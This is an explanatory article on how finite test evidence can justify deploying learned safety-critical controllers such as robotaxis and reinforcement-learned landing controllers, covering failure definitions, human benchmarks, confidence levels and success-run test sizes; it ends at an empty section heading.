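# Justifying the deployment of learned safety-critical controllers from finite test evidence

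## What deployment testing has to establish

A learned controller chooses physical actions using a policy learned from data or trial and error rather than rules that engineers wrote by hand. Examples include neural networks that steer cars or land aircraft. Before such a controller goes into ordinary use, its manufacturer, an operator or a public authority must decide whether it is safe enough. Much of the evidence comes from testing, which produces a finite record of miles driven or landings made, with few or no failures. Based on that record, the decision-maker must approve the controller, reject it or ask for more testing.

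A failure here is the harmful event that the approval is meant to rule out or keep rare, such as a crash, an injury or an unsafe landing. A trial is one unit of testing, such as a landing, a trip, a scenario or a mile, that either ends in a failure or does not.

Developers have to freeze the controller's software and trained parameters before they start counting trials. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, builds its policy on this condition. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. A designer can assess a fixed system before use and assess each new version afresh, but the FAA still treats the assurance of adapting systems as a research topic. Littlewood (2000) reasoned similarly about conventional software in *The Problems of Assessing Software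 Reliability*. A repair can introduce a new fault of any size, so the conservative course is to treat a repaired program as new and count only its failure-free running since the last fix.

Public driving statistics often break this rule. Fortune (2025) reported that figures for one release of Tesla's driving software pooled data from before and after the company replaced hand-written highway commands with a neural network. When observers used only data from after the change, the improvement in highway miles per disengagement (a driver taking back control) looked much closer to linear than to the exponential rise Elon Musk had praised.

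### A car and a landing craft

Tesla's system also shows how far training can replace written rules. In a demonstration that InsideEVs described, Musk said that version 11 contained over 300,000 lines of C++ code and that version 12 had basically none of them. Version 12 has no line of code about roundabouts, yet the car waited at one for two other cars to pass. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi use "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, while the robotaxi company Waymo found that such networks alone did not meet its safety standard. Waymo (2026) describes an independent onboard layer that monitors every trajectory its main system proposes. That layer also uses AI, so the problem of validating a learned system applies to it too.

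The landing example is simpler and comes from simulation. In *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, Jiang and Yang (2026) trained controllers to land an aircraft-like vehicle moving in two dimensions. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself towards those that earn a higher numerical reward. The controller receives the vehicle's position, altitude, speeds, pitch angle and pitch rate, and it sets the thrust and the elevator. A landing counts as safe only if the vehicle touches down close to the target, slowly enough, at the right horizontal speed, nearly level and with both legs on the ground.

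Jiang and Yang did not use the reward to decide whether to approve the controller. Several versions earned large rewards and still landed unsafely. They also counted only landings made after they had frozen a version of the controller. Including landings from the training period would have made the controller look better than it was.

### Wear, faults and learned behaviour

Reliability testing was developed for physical parts, which fail when, for example, a bearing wears, a wire breaks or a particle strikes a chip. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, note that software differs because its faults are present from the first day and remain throughout the system's life. A program gives a right or wrong answer for each input, and its failures look random only because the inputs arrive in an unpredictable order. Littlewood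 concluded that engineers need probabilities for software just as they do for bearings, because a program that has failed on some input will, with rare exceptions, fail on it again, but nobody knows when that input will next occur.

Like software, a frozen neural network does not wear out, and the uncertainty comes from the traffic, the wind and the sensor noise. Testing a hundred bearings shows how much bearings differ from one another, but a hundred cars running the same network all share its weaknesses. A larger fleet therefore gathers miles faster without averaging those weaknesses away.

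Learned controllers differ from hand-written software in what an engineer can check without running them. In conventional aviation software, designers derive detailed requirements from general ones and trace each piece of code back to them. The FAA observes that these links are broken in a learned system because nobody can trace thousands of numerical weights to a requirement. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer add that code coverage, the share of the code that tests have exercised, is no longer a meaningful measure of how thorough the tests are. Every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100%. They also caution that a trained network is neither random nor unpredictable. It responds consistently to similar inputs, but its logic comes from correlations in data.

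In the Tesla demonstration, the car slowed at one stop sign but did not halt, and it drove over the painted marker. A Tesla engineer said that only 0.5% of human drivers stop completely at such signs. If the car learned this behaviour from its training data, there was no faulty line of code for a reviewer to find.

Safety engineers normally list a system's failure modes and work out the effects of each. A failure mode is a distinct way of failing with a common cause, such as not recognising a stopped school bus. The FAA also concedes that a learned system's anomalous behaviour may not be identified "or even identifiable". Because design review is weaker for such a system, its assessment has to rely more on observing it in operation. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) make this argument about autonomous vehicles in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

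### Failures per trial, per mile and per hour

Engineers measure how often a system fails either as a failure probability, the chance of failure in a single trial, or as a failure rate, the expected number of failures per mile or per hour. A failure probability suits a system that acts only when something goes wrong. Littlewood's example is the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain, which was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. A failure rate suits a system that works continuously, such as flight-control software, which might be allowed one failure in a billion flight hours.

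A failure probability is meaningful only with its unit, such as per mission or per input. Butler and Finelli consider a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If it processes ten inputs a second, it handles 360,000 inputs in that time, so the permitted failure probability per input is about three in a thousand trillion.

Whether the statistics are valid also depends on what counts as a trial. Most standard methods assume that trials are independent and identically distributed, meaning that they are drawn from the same distribution of conditions and that no trial's outcome depends on another's. Consecutive miles of one trip violate this assumption because they share a road, the same weather and often the same traffic. Whole trips come closer to meeting it, though trips made during the same storm would still violate it.

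### The conditions behind the number

A controller's failure probability depends on the conditions in which it operates. The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which the designers built the system, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. The operational profile adds how often each condition occurs in real use. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) describes the operational profile as a design domain with a specified probability distribution over it.

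A controller's failure rate depends on how often it meets each operating condition. Suppose a landing controller fails once in 10 landings in a strong crosswind and once in 1,000 otherwise. At an airfield where one landing in 100 meets a strong crosswind, it would fail about 20 times in 10,000 landings, or one in 500. At a coastal airfield where one landing in five does, it would fail about 208 times, or roughly one in 48. Both airfields lie within the same design domain and the controller is identical, but a failure rate correctly estimated from landings at the first airfield would be about ten times too low for the second.

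### Ten successes and two hundred

Ten safe landings out of ten and 200 out of 200 both give a success rate of 100%, but a poor controller is more likely to produce the first record by luck. Jiang and Yang use this example to explain why an observed rate is not enough for a decision.

| True failure probability | Chance of 10 safe landings in 10 | Chance of 200 safe landings in 200 |
|---|---|---|
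| 1 in 10 | 35% | less than one in a billion |
| 1 in 20 | 60% | about 1 in 29,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 82% |

A controller that fails one landing in 10 has more than a one-in-three chance of completing ten test landings without a failure, so ten successes do little to rule it out. Two hundred successes all but rule it out, but they are much weaker evidence against a controller that fails once in 100 landings, and almost no evidence against one that fails once in 1,000. So 200 clean landings become weaker evidence as the reliability requirement gets stricter.

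### Two meanings of confidence

People usually report test results with a "confidence", a word with two meanings that Zhao, Salako and colleagues call radically different.

Frequentist confidence describes the test. Suppose a controller must fail no more than one landing in 20 and is approved after 59 safe landings in a row. A controller that fails exactly one in 20 has slightly less than a 5% chance of passing, and a worse one has a smaller chance. The confidence level is one minus the highest chance that a system failing the requirement would pass, so here it is 95%. A test planned this way is called a reliability demonstration test, or a success run if a single failure means rejection. For a success run, a short formula gives the number of trials needed for any failure limit and confidence level.

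We can't infer from that 95% how likely any particular approved controller is to be good. If a developer submits 1,000 controllers that each fail slightly more than one landing in 20, nearly 50 of them will pass even though the test meets its 95% guarantee. Every one of those approvals will be a false approval, meaning that the controller's true failure probability exceeds the limit.

Bayesian confidence is a probability about the controller itself. The assessor assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates before the test, called the prior, and updates them with the results to get the posterior. Suppose that 50 of every 100 controllers that reach this stage fail in 1% of landings and the other 50 fail in 10%. After ten landings, about 45 of the better controllers and 17 of the worse ones will have had no failures. A controller with ten successes therefore has about a 72% chance of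 being one of the better ones. If only five of every 100 were better ones, the same test would leave between four and five of them and about 33 worse ones, and the probability would drop to 12%.

This is the quantity a decision-maker wants, but it depends on the prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues warn that when tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion is highly sensitive to assumptions the assessor may have chosen for mathematical convenience. Their remedy is conservative Bayesian inference, which uses only the prior beliefs the assessor can defend and computes the worst conclusion consistent with them.

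Jiang and Yang used a convenient prior, uniform over all success probabilities from zero to one, and required a landing success probability of at least 95%. One controller landed safely in 95.7% of its trials and would have passed a simple comparison, but the posterior probability that it met the requirement was only 0.57. For another controller, which landed safely in 99.0% of its trials, that probability was 0.96. This caution is sensible near the limit, but a uniform prior is an odd belief about a finished product because it implies only a 5% chance, before any trials, that the product meets the requirement. A 95% requirement would also allow one unsafe landing in 20, which is acceptable for a simulated test bed but not for a passenger aircraft.

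### From a test result to a release

Test results feed into conformity assessment, the process by which a manufacturer or an outside body shows that a product meets set requirements. In American aviation, for instance, the designer must show that equipment performs its intended function and that any failures are mitigated to an acceptable level. In some industries the process ends in type approval, an authority's certificate that a vehicle or part design meets the rules and may be sold. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes an emerging consensus in industry and academia for using safety cases with learned systems.

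Whatever the procedure, the person who signs off on a release has to judge how far a finite number of trials, together with what engineers know from other sources, supports it. They also have to judge whether this evidence still supports the release when nobody can list all the ways the controller might fail.

Counting failures does not require a list of failure modes. The count includes failures that nobody foresaw, provided that the trials contain the conditions that trigger them about as often as real use does. This is hard to achieve for rare conditions, and the faults they reveal can be difficult to fix. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that US regulators opened a query in November 2026 into Waymo robotaxis that had passed stopped school buses. Most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed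 a remedy.

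## Writing down the claim to be tested

The claim "this robotaxi is safe enough" cannot be tested, because it does not specify which result would contradict it. Before testing, a developer has to specify the event that counts as a failure, the unit of exposure, the operating conditions, the limit on the failure rate and the confidence level. One complete claim would be that a given software release, on San Francisco's surface streets and in the mix of districts that the service covers, has at most 0.39 crashes per million miles that kill or seriously injure someone, to be shown at 95% confidence.

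All five should be written down before the first trial, because someone who picks the event afterwards can usually find one on which the controller happened to do well.

### The event

Deaths are the outcome people most want to prevent, and few go unrecorded, but they are so rare that a test programme will probably contain none, whether the controller is good or mediocre. Minor crashes are common enough to count, but many of those involving human drivers go unrecorded. Waymo cites official estimates that US drivers do not report 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police. Robotaxi companies have to report almost any contact, and in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile per hour. Comparing the two sets of records would therefore make the robotaxi look worse than it is.

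Most developers therefore choose something in between. In June 2025, Waymo (2025) narrowed its main public comparison to crashes with a serious injury or worse, crashes with any reported injury, and crashes in which an airbag deployed. Counting airbag deployments does not require anyone to judge how badly a person was hurt, and airbags deploy even in empty cars, but a car can kill a pedestrian without its airbags deploying.

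The claim needs the words "or worse" because, if a developer counted only serious injuries, a controller that turned them into deaths would appear to improve. The claim also has to specify whose injuries count. Waymo uses the worst injury to anyone in the crash, inside or outside its vehicle, so a robotaxi can't score well by protecting its passengers in ways that put other people at greater risk.

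### The unit of exposure

A failure rate per mile is the easiest to compare with human driving, because road statistics use miles. Rates per hour suit aircraft systems and electronic parts, and rates per trip suit systems whose risk is concentrated at one stage, such as landing. Emergency equipment, such as the Sizewell B software, needs a limit on the probability of failure per demand, and some of it also needs a limit in a second unit. An automatic emergency brake, for example, needs one limit on the probability of missing a real hazard in each emergency and another on the rate of needless braking per mile.

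Scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, let engineers test dangerous moments directly. They can convert a pass rate over scenarios into a failure rate on the road only after weighting the scenarios by the operational profile.

Changing the unit can change how strict a limit is. A limit of one death per 10 million hours allows one death per 200 million miles for a vehicle that averages 20 miles per hour, but only one per 600 million miles for a vehicle that averages 60.

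Inverting the rate to miles per crash also misleads. In an example on Waymo's page, one system drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles per crash, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

### Which human, on which roads

The most common limit is the rate at which people fail at the same task. For US road deaths, the rate was 1.09 per 100 million vehicle miles in 2013, which RAND used in its 2016 calculation of how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, estimated the rate at 1.10 for 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024, in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). The latest figure, from NHTSA's *Trump's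 Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is 1.02 for January to June 2026. This should not replace an annual figure, because the rate for the first half of 2025 was 1.05, lower than for the full year. The rate changes from year to year, so a claim has to name the year it uses. A car that matched the 2024 rate would exceed the 2025 rate by about 8%.

These averages include drunk drivers. Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* that 11,904 of the 39,254 deaths in 2024 involved a driver over the alcohol limit. If such drivers cover only a small share of the miles, leaving them out would lower the 2024 rate from 1.19 to roughly 0.83. Nobody knows that share well, which is one reason Waymo compares its cars with all drivers in the same area rather than with sober, attentive ones. The comparison with all drivers measures the effect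 on today's roads, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober friend needs the stricter comparison with sober, attentive drivers.

The human crash benchmark depends more on location than on the year. Waymo's human benchmark for crashes with any injury is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Both benchmarks exclude freeways, and Waymo weights them towards the districts where its cars drive most. It cannot adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

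### Numbers in laws and standards

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs type approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles and lets manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one per 10 million hours, as an "indicative" criterion that "could be considered" for market introduction. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can show the absence of unreasonable risk. The Commission defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than manual driving poses in comparable services and situations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 but did not change the footnote.

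The figure of 10⁻⁷ is an example, not Europe's legal limit for driverless cars, as people sometimes claim. In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (2024), voluntary guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues explain that it was drawn from accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars across the EU. They suggest deriving a limit for each use, so that a robotaxi is compared with taxis and a shuttle with buses, and they allow rates per kilometre or per trip. They also warn that drivers in fatal accidents do not represent the competent and careful driver also mentioned in the regulation, and suggest a stricter threshold to compensate.

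Their taxi comparison is sensible but hard to carry out. Waymo reports that no public data give crash and mileage figures for taxis or ride-hailing across a wide range of outcomes.

ISO 26262, the international standard on faults in road vehicles' electronics, has firmer numbers, but they cover only random hardware failures. Its target is fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours for the most dangerous class of hazard, and fewer than one per 10 million hours for the two classes below. It has no equivalent figure for software, so a car whose cameras and processors never break could meet the hardware target even if its neural network mistook a cyclist for a shadow.

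A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf et al., 2025) describes how an engineer using the standard derives a risk limit from a benchmark, and then a test target from that limit. The benchmark depends on the principle used to decide whether a risk is acceptable. One principle requires the new system to be at least as good overall as what it replaces, and another requires it to prevent more harm than it causes. A third requires engineers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably possible, and a fourth ties the limit to the lowest natural death rate of any age group.

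In the standard's example, the hazard is an emergency brake that stops the car needlessly, causing the car behind to hit it. Engineers divide the total distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions to get the average distance between collisions. The brake may then act needlessly no more than once in that distance, and a safety factor can tighten the limit further. This limit is cautious because most needless braking causes no collision.

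Aviation's figure of one in a billion per flight hour applies to a single failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. Regulators started from about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of these to the aircraft's systems, which gave one per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share. Engineers can divide a risk budget this way only after listing the failure conditions, and developers of learned controllers find that step the hardest.

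### The confidence level

Waymo uses a 95% confidence level and describes it as the standard in most statistical testing. That level is a convention and isn't based on anything specific to crashes or landings. A higher level lowers the chance of false approval but requires a longer test. Going from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more failure-free miles.

A limit means little without its confidence level. The same failure-free record that supports a limit of 0.39 crashes per million miles at 95% confidence also supports 0.60 at 99% and 0.30 at 90%. A developer can make the limit look better by lowering the confidence level and disclosing it only in small print.

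Suppose a release is tested against three claims, each at 95% confidence. If it must pass all three, a controller that exceeds any one of the limits has at most a 5% chance of passing. If the developer may instead publish any claim that passes, a controller slightly over all three limits has up to a 15% chance of being advertised as safe.

### "At least as safe as a human driver"

Take a robotaxi service in San Francisco whose developer promises that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The promise could become any of these claims:

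| Failure event | Human comparator | Average miles per event | Events expected in 10 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.10 per 100 million miles (all US roads, 2025) | 91 million | 0.1 |
| Crash with serious injury or worse | 0.39 per million miles (San Francisco) | 2.6 million | 4 |
| Crash with any injury | 6.71 per million miles (San Francisco) | 149,000 | 67 |
| Crash of any kind | 1 per 15,414 miles (San Francisco ride-hailing) | 15,414 | 649 |

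The most common event happens about 5,900 times as often as the rarest. After 10 million miles, a robotaxi with the same death rate as the comparator, or even twice that rate, would probably have had no deaths. Waymo has driven 271 million miles without a human driver and still does not compare deaths separately, because that is too few miles for a statistically meaningful result.

The rows in the table above come from different populations. The figure for crashes of any kind comes from a study that *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reviews and criticises, partly because some of the study's choices make human drivers look worse. A developer who preferred official statistics could use the 2022 national rate of police-reported crashes, 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. That is about a twentieth of the ride-hailing rate and lower than San Francisco's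 rate for injury crashes alone. An "all crashes" claim based on the national rate would therefore be about twice as strict as the "any injury" claim in the table.

A fleet operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so it has to compare its rate with the 3.3 vehicles in crashes per million miles. US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles that year, a lower figure because the average crash involved nearly two vehicles. Measured against 1.9, a robotaxi that crashed as often as the average driver would appear to crash 1.8 times as often. The death rate has a similar problem, because a death in a two-car crash is counted once but spread over the miles of both cars. A small fleet that counts every death in its crashes is therefore held to a somewhat stricter standard than the average driver.

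For a first release, testing can realistically check only the injury claims. Meeting them would not show that a controller reduces deaths, because it could halve minor injuries and still cause more deaths if its rare failures happened at full speed.

### How a claim goes wrong

A controller can be safe on average but dangerous in one kind of situation. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Across all types, they had about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 for the human benchmark. Even if they had been in twice as many rear-end injury crashes as human drivers, their total would still have been 58% below the benchmark, so a claim about the total would have passed easily.

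An overall figure can also hide a worse outcome for one group of people. US road deaths fell by about 6.7% in 2025, while Potter reports that cyclist deaths rose 4% to 1,148. Ciuffo and colleagues caution that simply adding up the remaining risks from rare conditions can lead to wrong conclusions.

Comparing a controller with human drivers on other roads can make it look safer or less safe than it is. A Phoenix robotaxi with three injury crashes per million miles would have a rate about 50% higher than that of Phoenix drivers, but less than half that of San Francisco drivers. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, warns that companies have an incentive to drive in easy conditions and compare the result with an average that includes hard ones.

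Koopman gives another example, counting only the crashes for which the company's car was mostly to blame. Leaving out crashes that no controller can prevent, such as being hit by another driver at a red light, has some appeal, but human drivers suffer them too, so the benchmark already includes them. An at-fault count would also leave out many crashes caused by needless braking, because the law will often blame the driver behind. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and the European definition of unreasonable risk makes no exception for blame either.

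Developers can also replace the event with a score, such as the reward that Jiang and Yang left out of their approval decision. A robotaxi that completes 99.9% of its trips may have crashed or pulled over safely on the other 0.1%, so an assessor cannot infer from its completion rate how often it hurts people.

### More than a net rate

More fundamentally, Koopman objects that even an honestly reported rate leaves out much of what people mean by safety. A vehicle could halve total deaths while killing more pedestrians, which would shift risk from people who chose to ride in it to people who did not. Negligent driving also matters, even when nobody is hurt. For example, Waymo robotaxis have passed stopped school buses, which would not change any crash rate unless they hit a child.

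One argument for the net rate is that it counts everyone, including people whom a delay would harm. Waymo cites a RAND study that found that releasing a system only slightly better than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for a much better one. Anyone who would block such a system because its remaining crashes are badly distributed should state how many extra deaths they would accept to avoid that distribution.

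Still, the developer can build Koopman's point into the claim by setting separate limits for pedestrians, cyclists and known dangerous situations, and by adding rules that the controller must follow whatever its average performance. The European rules already do both. For example, an automated vehicle travelling at up to 60 kilometres per hour must avoid hitting a pedestrian who walks into its path in plain view, and its manufacturer must not put the lives of people inside the vehicle above those of people outside. Waymo likewise uses its safety case to judge whether its system is "safe enough", and uses crash rates to check that judgement after release.

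Separate limits require more testing because each one concerns a rarer event than the total. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers would have about 65 cyclist-injury crashes over 271 million miles, compared with more than 1,000 injury crashes of all kinds. A developer who adds a limit for cyclists at night in the rain will have almost no crashes to count. Rules avoid this problem, but only for situations that someone has thought of.

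## How many failure-free tests are needed

Once a developer has written down the claim, they can calculate how long the test must be. The simplest plan is the success run, which allows no failures. Engineers usually state its formula in terms of reliability, which is one minus the failure probability. A controller that fails one landing in 20 has a reliability of 0.95.

### The multiplication rule

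To find the chance that several independent events all happen, multiply their separate chances together. If each landing is safe with probability R and no landing affects another, the chance of n safe landings in a row is Rⁿ. For a controller exactly at the required reliability, this chance must be no more than 1 − C, where C is the confidence level:

Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Take logarithms of both sides and divide by ln(R). Because ln(R) is negative, the inequality reverses:

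n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Showing a reliability of 0.95 with 95% confidence requires ln(0.05)/ln(0.95) = 58.4 failure-free trials, which rounds up to 59. The calculation needs only the borderline case, a reliability of exactly 0.95, because a less reliable controller is even less likely to pass.

| Failure probability to rule out | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
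| 1 in 10 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 20 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Showing with 99% confidence that a controller meets a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands, like that for the Sizewell B software, would take 4,603 failure-free demands. A limit ten times stricter would take about ten times as many.

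The formula comes from factory inspection, and Jose (2023), in *Deriving the Success Run Theorem*, points out that it assumes a very large batch. In a small batch, removing one part changes the odds for the next. A frozen controller can always make another landing, so it avoids this problem, but the landings must still be independent. The formula applies unchanged to learned policies. In *CORE-RL* (2026), for example, it gives about 45 failure-free runs to show with 90% confidence that a simulated robot's policy fails no more than 5% of the time.

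### Counting miles

If a controller fails at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving m miles without a failure is e^(−λm). Setting this equal to 1 − C, where C is the confidence level, gives m = −ln(1 − C) / λ. At 95% confidence, −ln(1 − C) is 2.996, so m is about 3/λ. Showing at this confidence level that a controller's rate of serious-injury crashes is below San Francisco's benchmark of 0.39 per million miles would take about 7.7 million miles without such a crash.

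Some analysts add a safety factor. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) sets a limit of 7.1 failures per billion miles, half its figure for human drivers, and doubles the required failure-free distance to 844 million miles. Doubling the distance is the same as raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.75%, so stating the higher level would be clearer.

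### Failing a good controller

The confidence level limits only the chance that a bad controller passes, so a good controller can still be likely to fail the test. A controller that fails one landing in 100 has a fifth of the 5% failure rate that the 59-trial test sets as its limit, yet its chance of 59 clean landings is only 0.99⁵⁹, or 55%. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to fail no more than about one landing in 560, which is 28 times better than the limit. The same ratio holds for any success run at 95% confidence, however strict the limit.

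A longer test that allows a few failures passes good controllers more often and is just as strict with bad ones. Suppose the plan allows one failure in 93 landings. A controller that fails one landing in 20 has a 0.85% chance of no failures (0.95⁹³) and a 4.15% chance of exactly one (93 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹²). Its total chance of passing is 5.0%, so the plan has the same 95% confidence as the 59-trial run. Each additional allowed failure adds a term of the same kind, and ReliaSoft's *Using the Cumulative Binomial Equation for Reliability Demonstration Test Design* gives the general equation.

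| Failures allowed | Trials for 95% confidence in 0.95 | Chance of passing if 1 landing in 50 fails | Chance of passing if 1 landing in 100 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 63% | 93% |

For a rate per mile, the multiplier rises from 3 to 4.74 with one allowed failure, 6.30 with two and 7.75 with three. The success run therefore needs the fewest miles to reach a given confidence level, but it is a poor choice for a developer whose controller is good but not excellent.

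The developer has to choose the number of allowed failures in advance. If they plan 59 landings but extend the test to 93 after one failure, a controller at the limit has a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%.

### Testing until it passes

The 95% guarantee covers a single attempt. If a controller fails one landing in 20 and its developer repeats the 59-landing run after each unsuccessful attempt, its chance of passing at least once is 22% within five attempts, 39% within ten and just over 50% within 14.

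These attempts are also short, because each one ends at the first failure. On average, the controller needs about 390 landings, including about 20 failures, to produce 59 clean ones in a row. The full record would show a failure rate of about 5%, but the final 59 landings alone look perfect. Even a controller that fails one landing in ten would produce 59 clean ones in a row after about 5,000 landings on average, which a developer with a fast simulator could easily simulate.

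The arithmetic is the same if the developer submits a newly trained version each time. One remedy is to fix the number of attempts beforehand and require higher confidence from each. With ten attempts, each would need 99.5% confidence, or 104 clean landings, to keep the overall chance of a false approval below 5%.

A failure in a safety-critical test usually leads to a repair, which complicates the count of failure-free tests. Littlewood and Wright (1997) note in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* that it is common to demand the removal of every known fault. A repaired controller should get a new test, but the developer still has to disclose the old one, because the failure is also evidence about how well the developer builds and checks controllers.

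Repairing faults as they appear also yields diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined failure data from a command-and-control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

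### Fewer units for longer

Car makers don't want to build 59 prototypes of every safety-relevant part, so they usually test fewer parts for longer than their design life (Feth, 2009, *Partially Passed Component Counting for Evaluating Reliability*).

Engineers often model the lifetime of a part with the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of surviving to time t is exp(−(t/η)^β). The scale η sets the typical lifetime, and the shape β describes ageing. If β is above 1, an old part is more likely than a new one to fail in the next hour, and if β is 1, age makes no difference.

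Suppose a part must have a 95% chance of surviving its design life, and experience with similar parts puts β at 2. Surviving two design lives is then as demanding as surviving one design life four times (2² = 4), so a borderline part has only an 81% chance of doing it (0.95⁴). A test to two design lives therefore needs 58.4 / 4 parts, which rounds up to 15, and a test to three needs only seven. However, Feth warns that plans with the same confidence can differ in how often they pass a reliable design, and that small samples lower its chance of approval.

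All of the saving comes from ageing. If β is 1, 30 parts have to run for two lives each, and the total running time is no shorter than before. A frozen neural network does not wear out, so its β is 1. If an assessor assumed a β of 2 anyway and accepted 15 clean runs of two landings each, a controller that fails one landing in 20 would pass 21% of the time. The assessor would report 95% confidence when the actual confidence was 79%.

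Hardware engineers also test parts under more stress than they will meet in use. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this works only if the engineer can name the stress and the system responds smoothly to it, and that software usually meets neither condition. Its failures come from particular combinations of events. A learned landing controller may be a partial exception, since a stronger crosswind probably makes landing harder. But a stopped school bus isn't a more severe version of an ordinary bus, so engineers can't test whether a car will recognise one by increasing some stress.

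### A billion hours

Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure.

Butler and Finelli calculated test times for their ten-hour mission, which has an even stricter limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. A system that just meets this limit fails on average once in 10 billion hours. With ten copies running continuously, the first failure would come after about 114,000 years on average, and with 10,000 copies, after about 114 years.

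Waiting for one failure is also a weak test. Butler and Finelli show that if it rejects only 5% of good systems, it accepts a system with ten times the failure rate more than half the time. To reduce the chance of accepting the worse system to about 1%, testers would have to wait for three failures, which would take about 342 years with 10,000 copies. These figures assume a constant failure rate, copies that run independently, and testing in real time.

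The last assumption matters because exposure depends on the number of inputs, not on elapsed time. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system receiving one input a month could meet the same standard after 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. At the same test speed, a flight controller that takes ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years. They add that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it, so real tests may run slower than real time.

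Littlewood and Strigini calculated how likely a program is to run for another t hours without failing after t₀ failure-free hours. If its failure rate is constant and the assessor starts with no preference among possible rates, the chance is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a one-in-1,000 chance of lasting another million. It would need a billion failure-free hours to have a 50% chance of lasting another billion.

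An assessor with better information can start from a stronger prior, but a short test adds little to it. In one example, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, and the assessor wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million more. One prior that leads to this conclusion already gives the program a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before any testing, and the test raises that to 50%.

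Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say their earlier work showed how much testing each claim needs at each confidence level and left readers to judge whether that much testing was practical. They reject the reading, often repeated by engineers, that it set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, on what anyone can claim for software. By 2011, cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but assessors also had to trust the simulator and the program that judged the results.

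One solution is to design the surrounding system so that it does not need an ultra-reliable program. Their 1993 paper cites British nuclear guidance under which safety analysts could never assume that software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Other safety equipment had to supply the rest of the protection. Supporting a claim at that level with 95% confidence takes 29,956 failure-free demands, which is many tests but would not take centuries to run.

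### The RAND calculations

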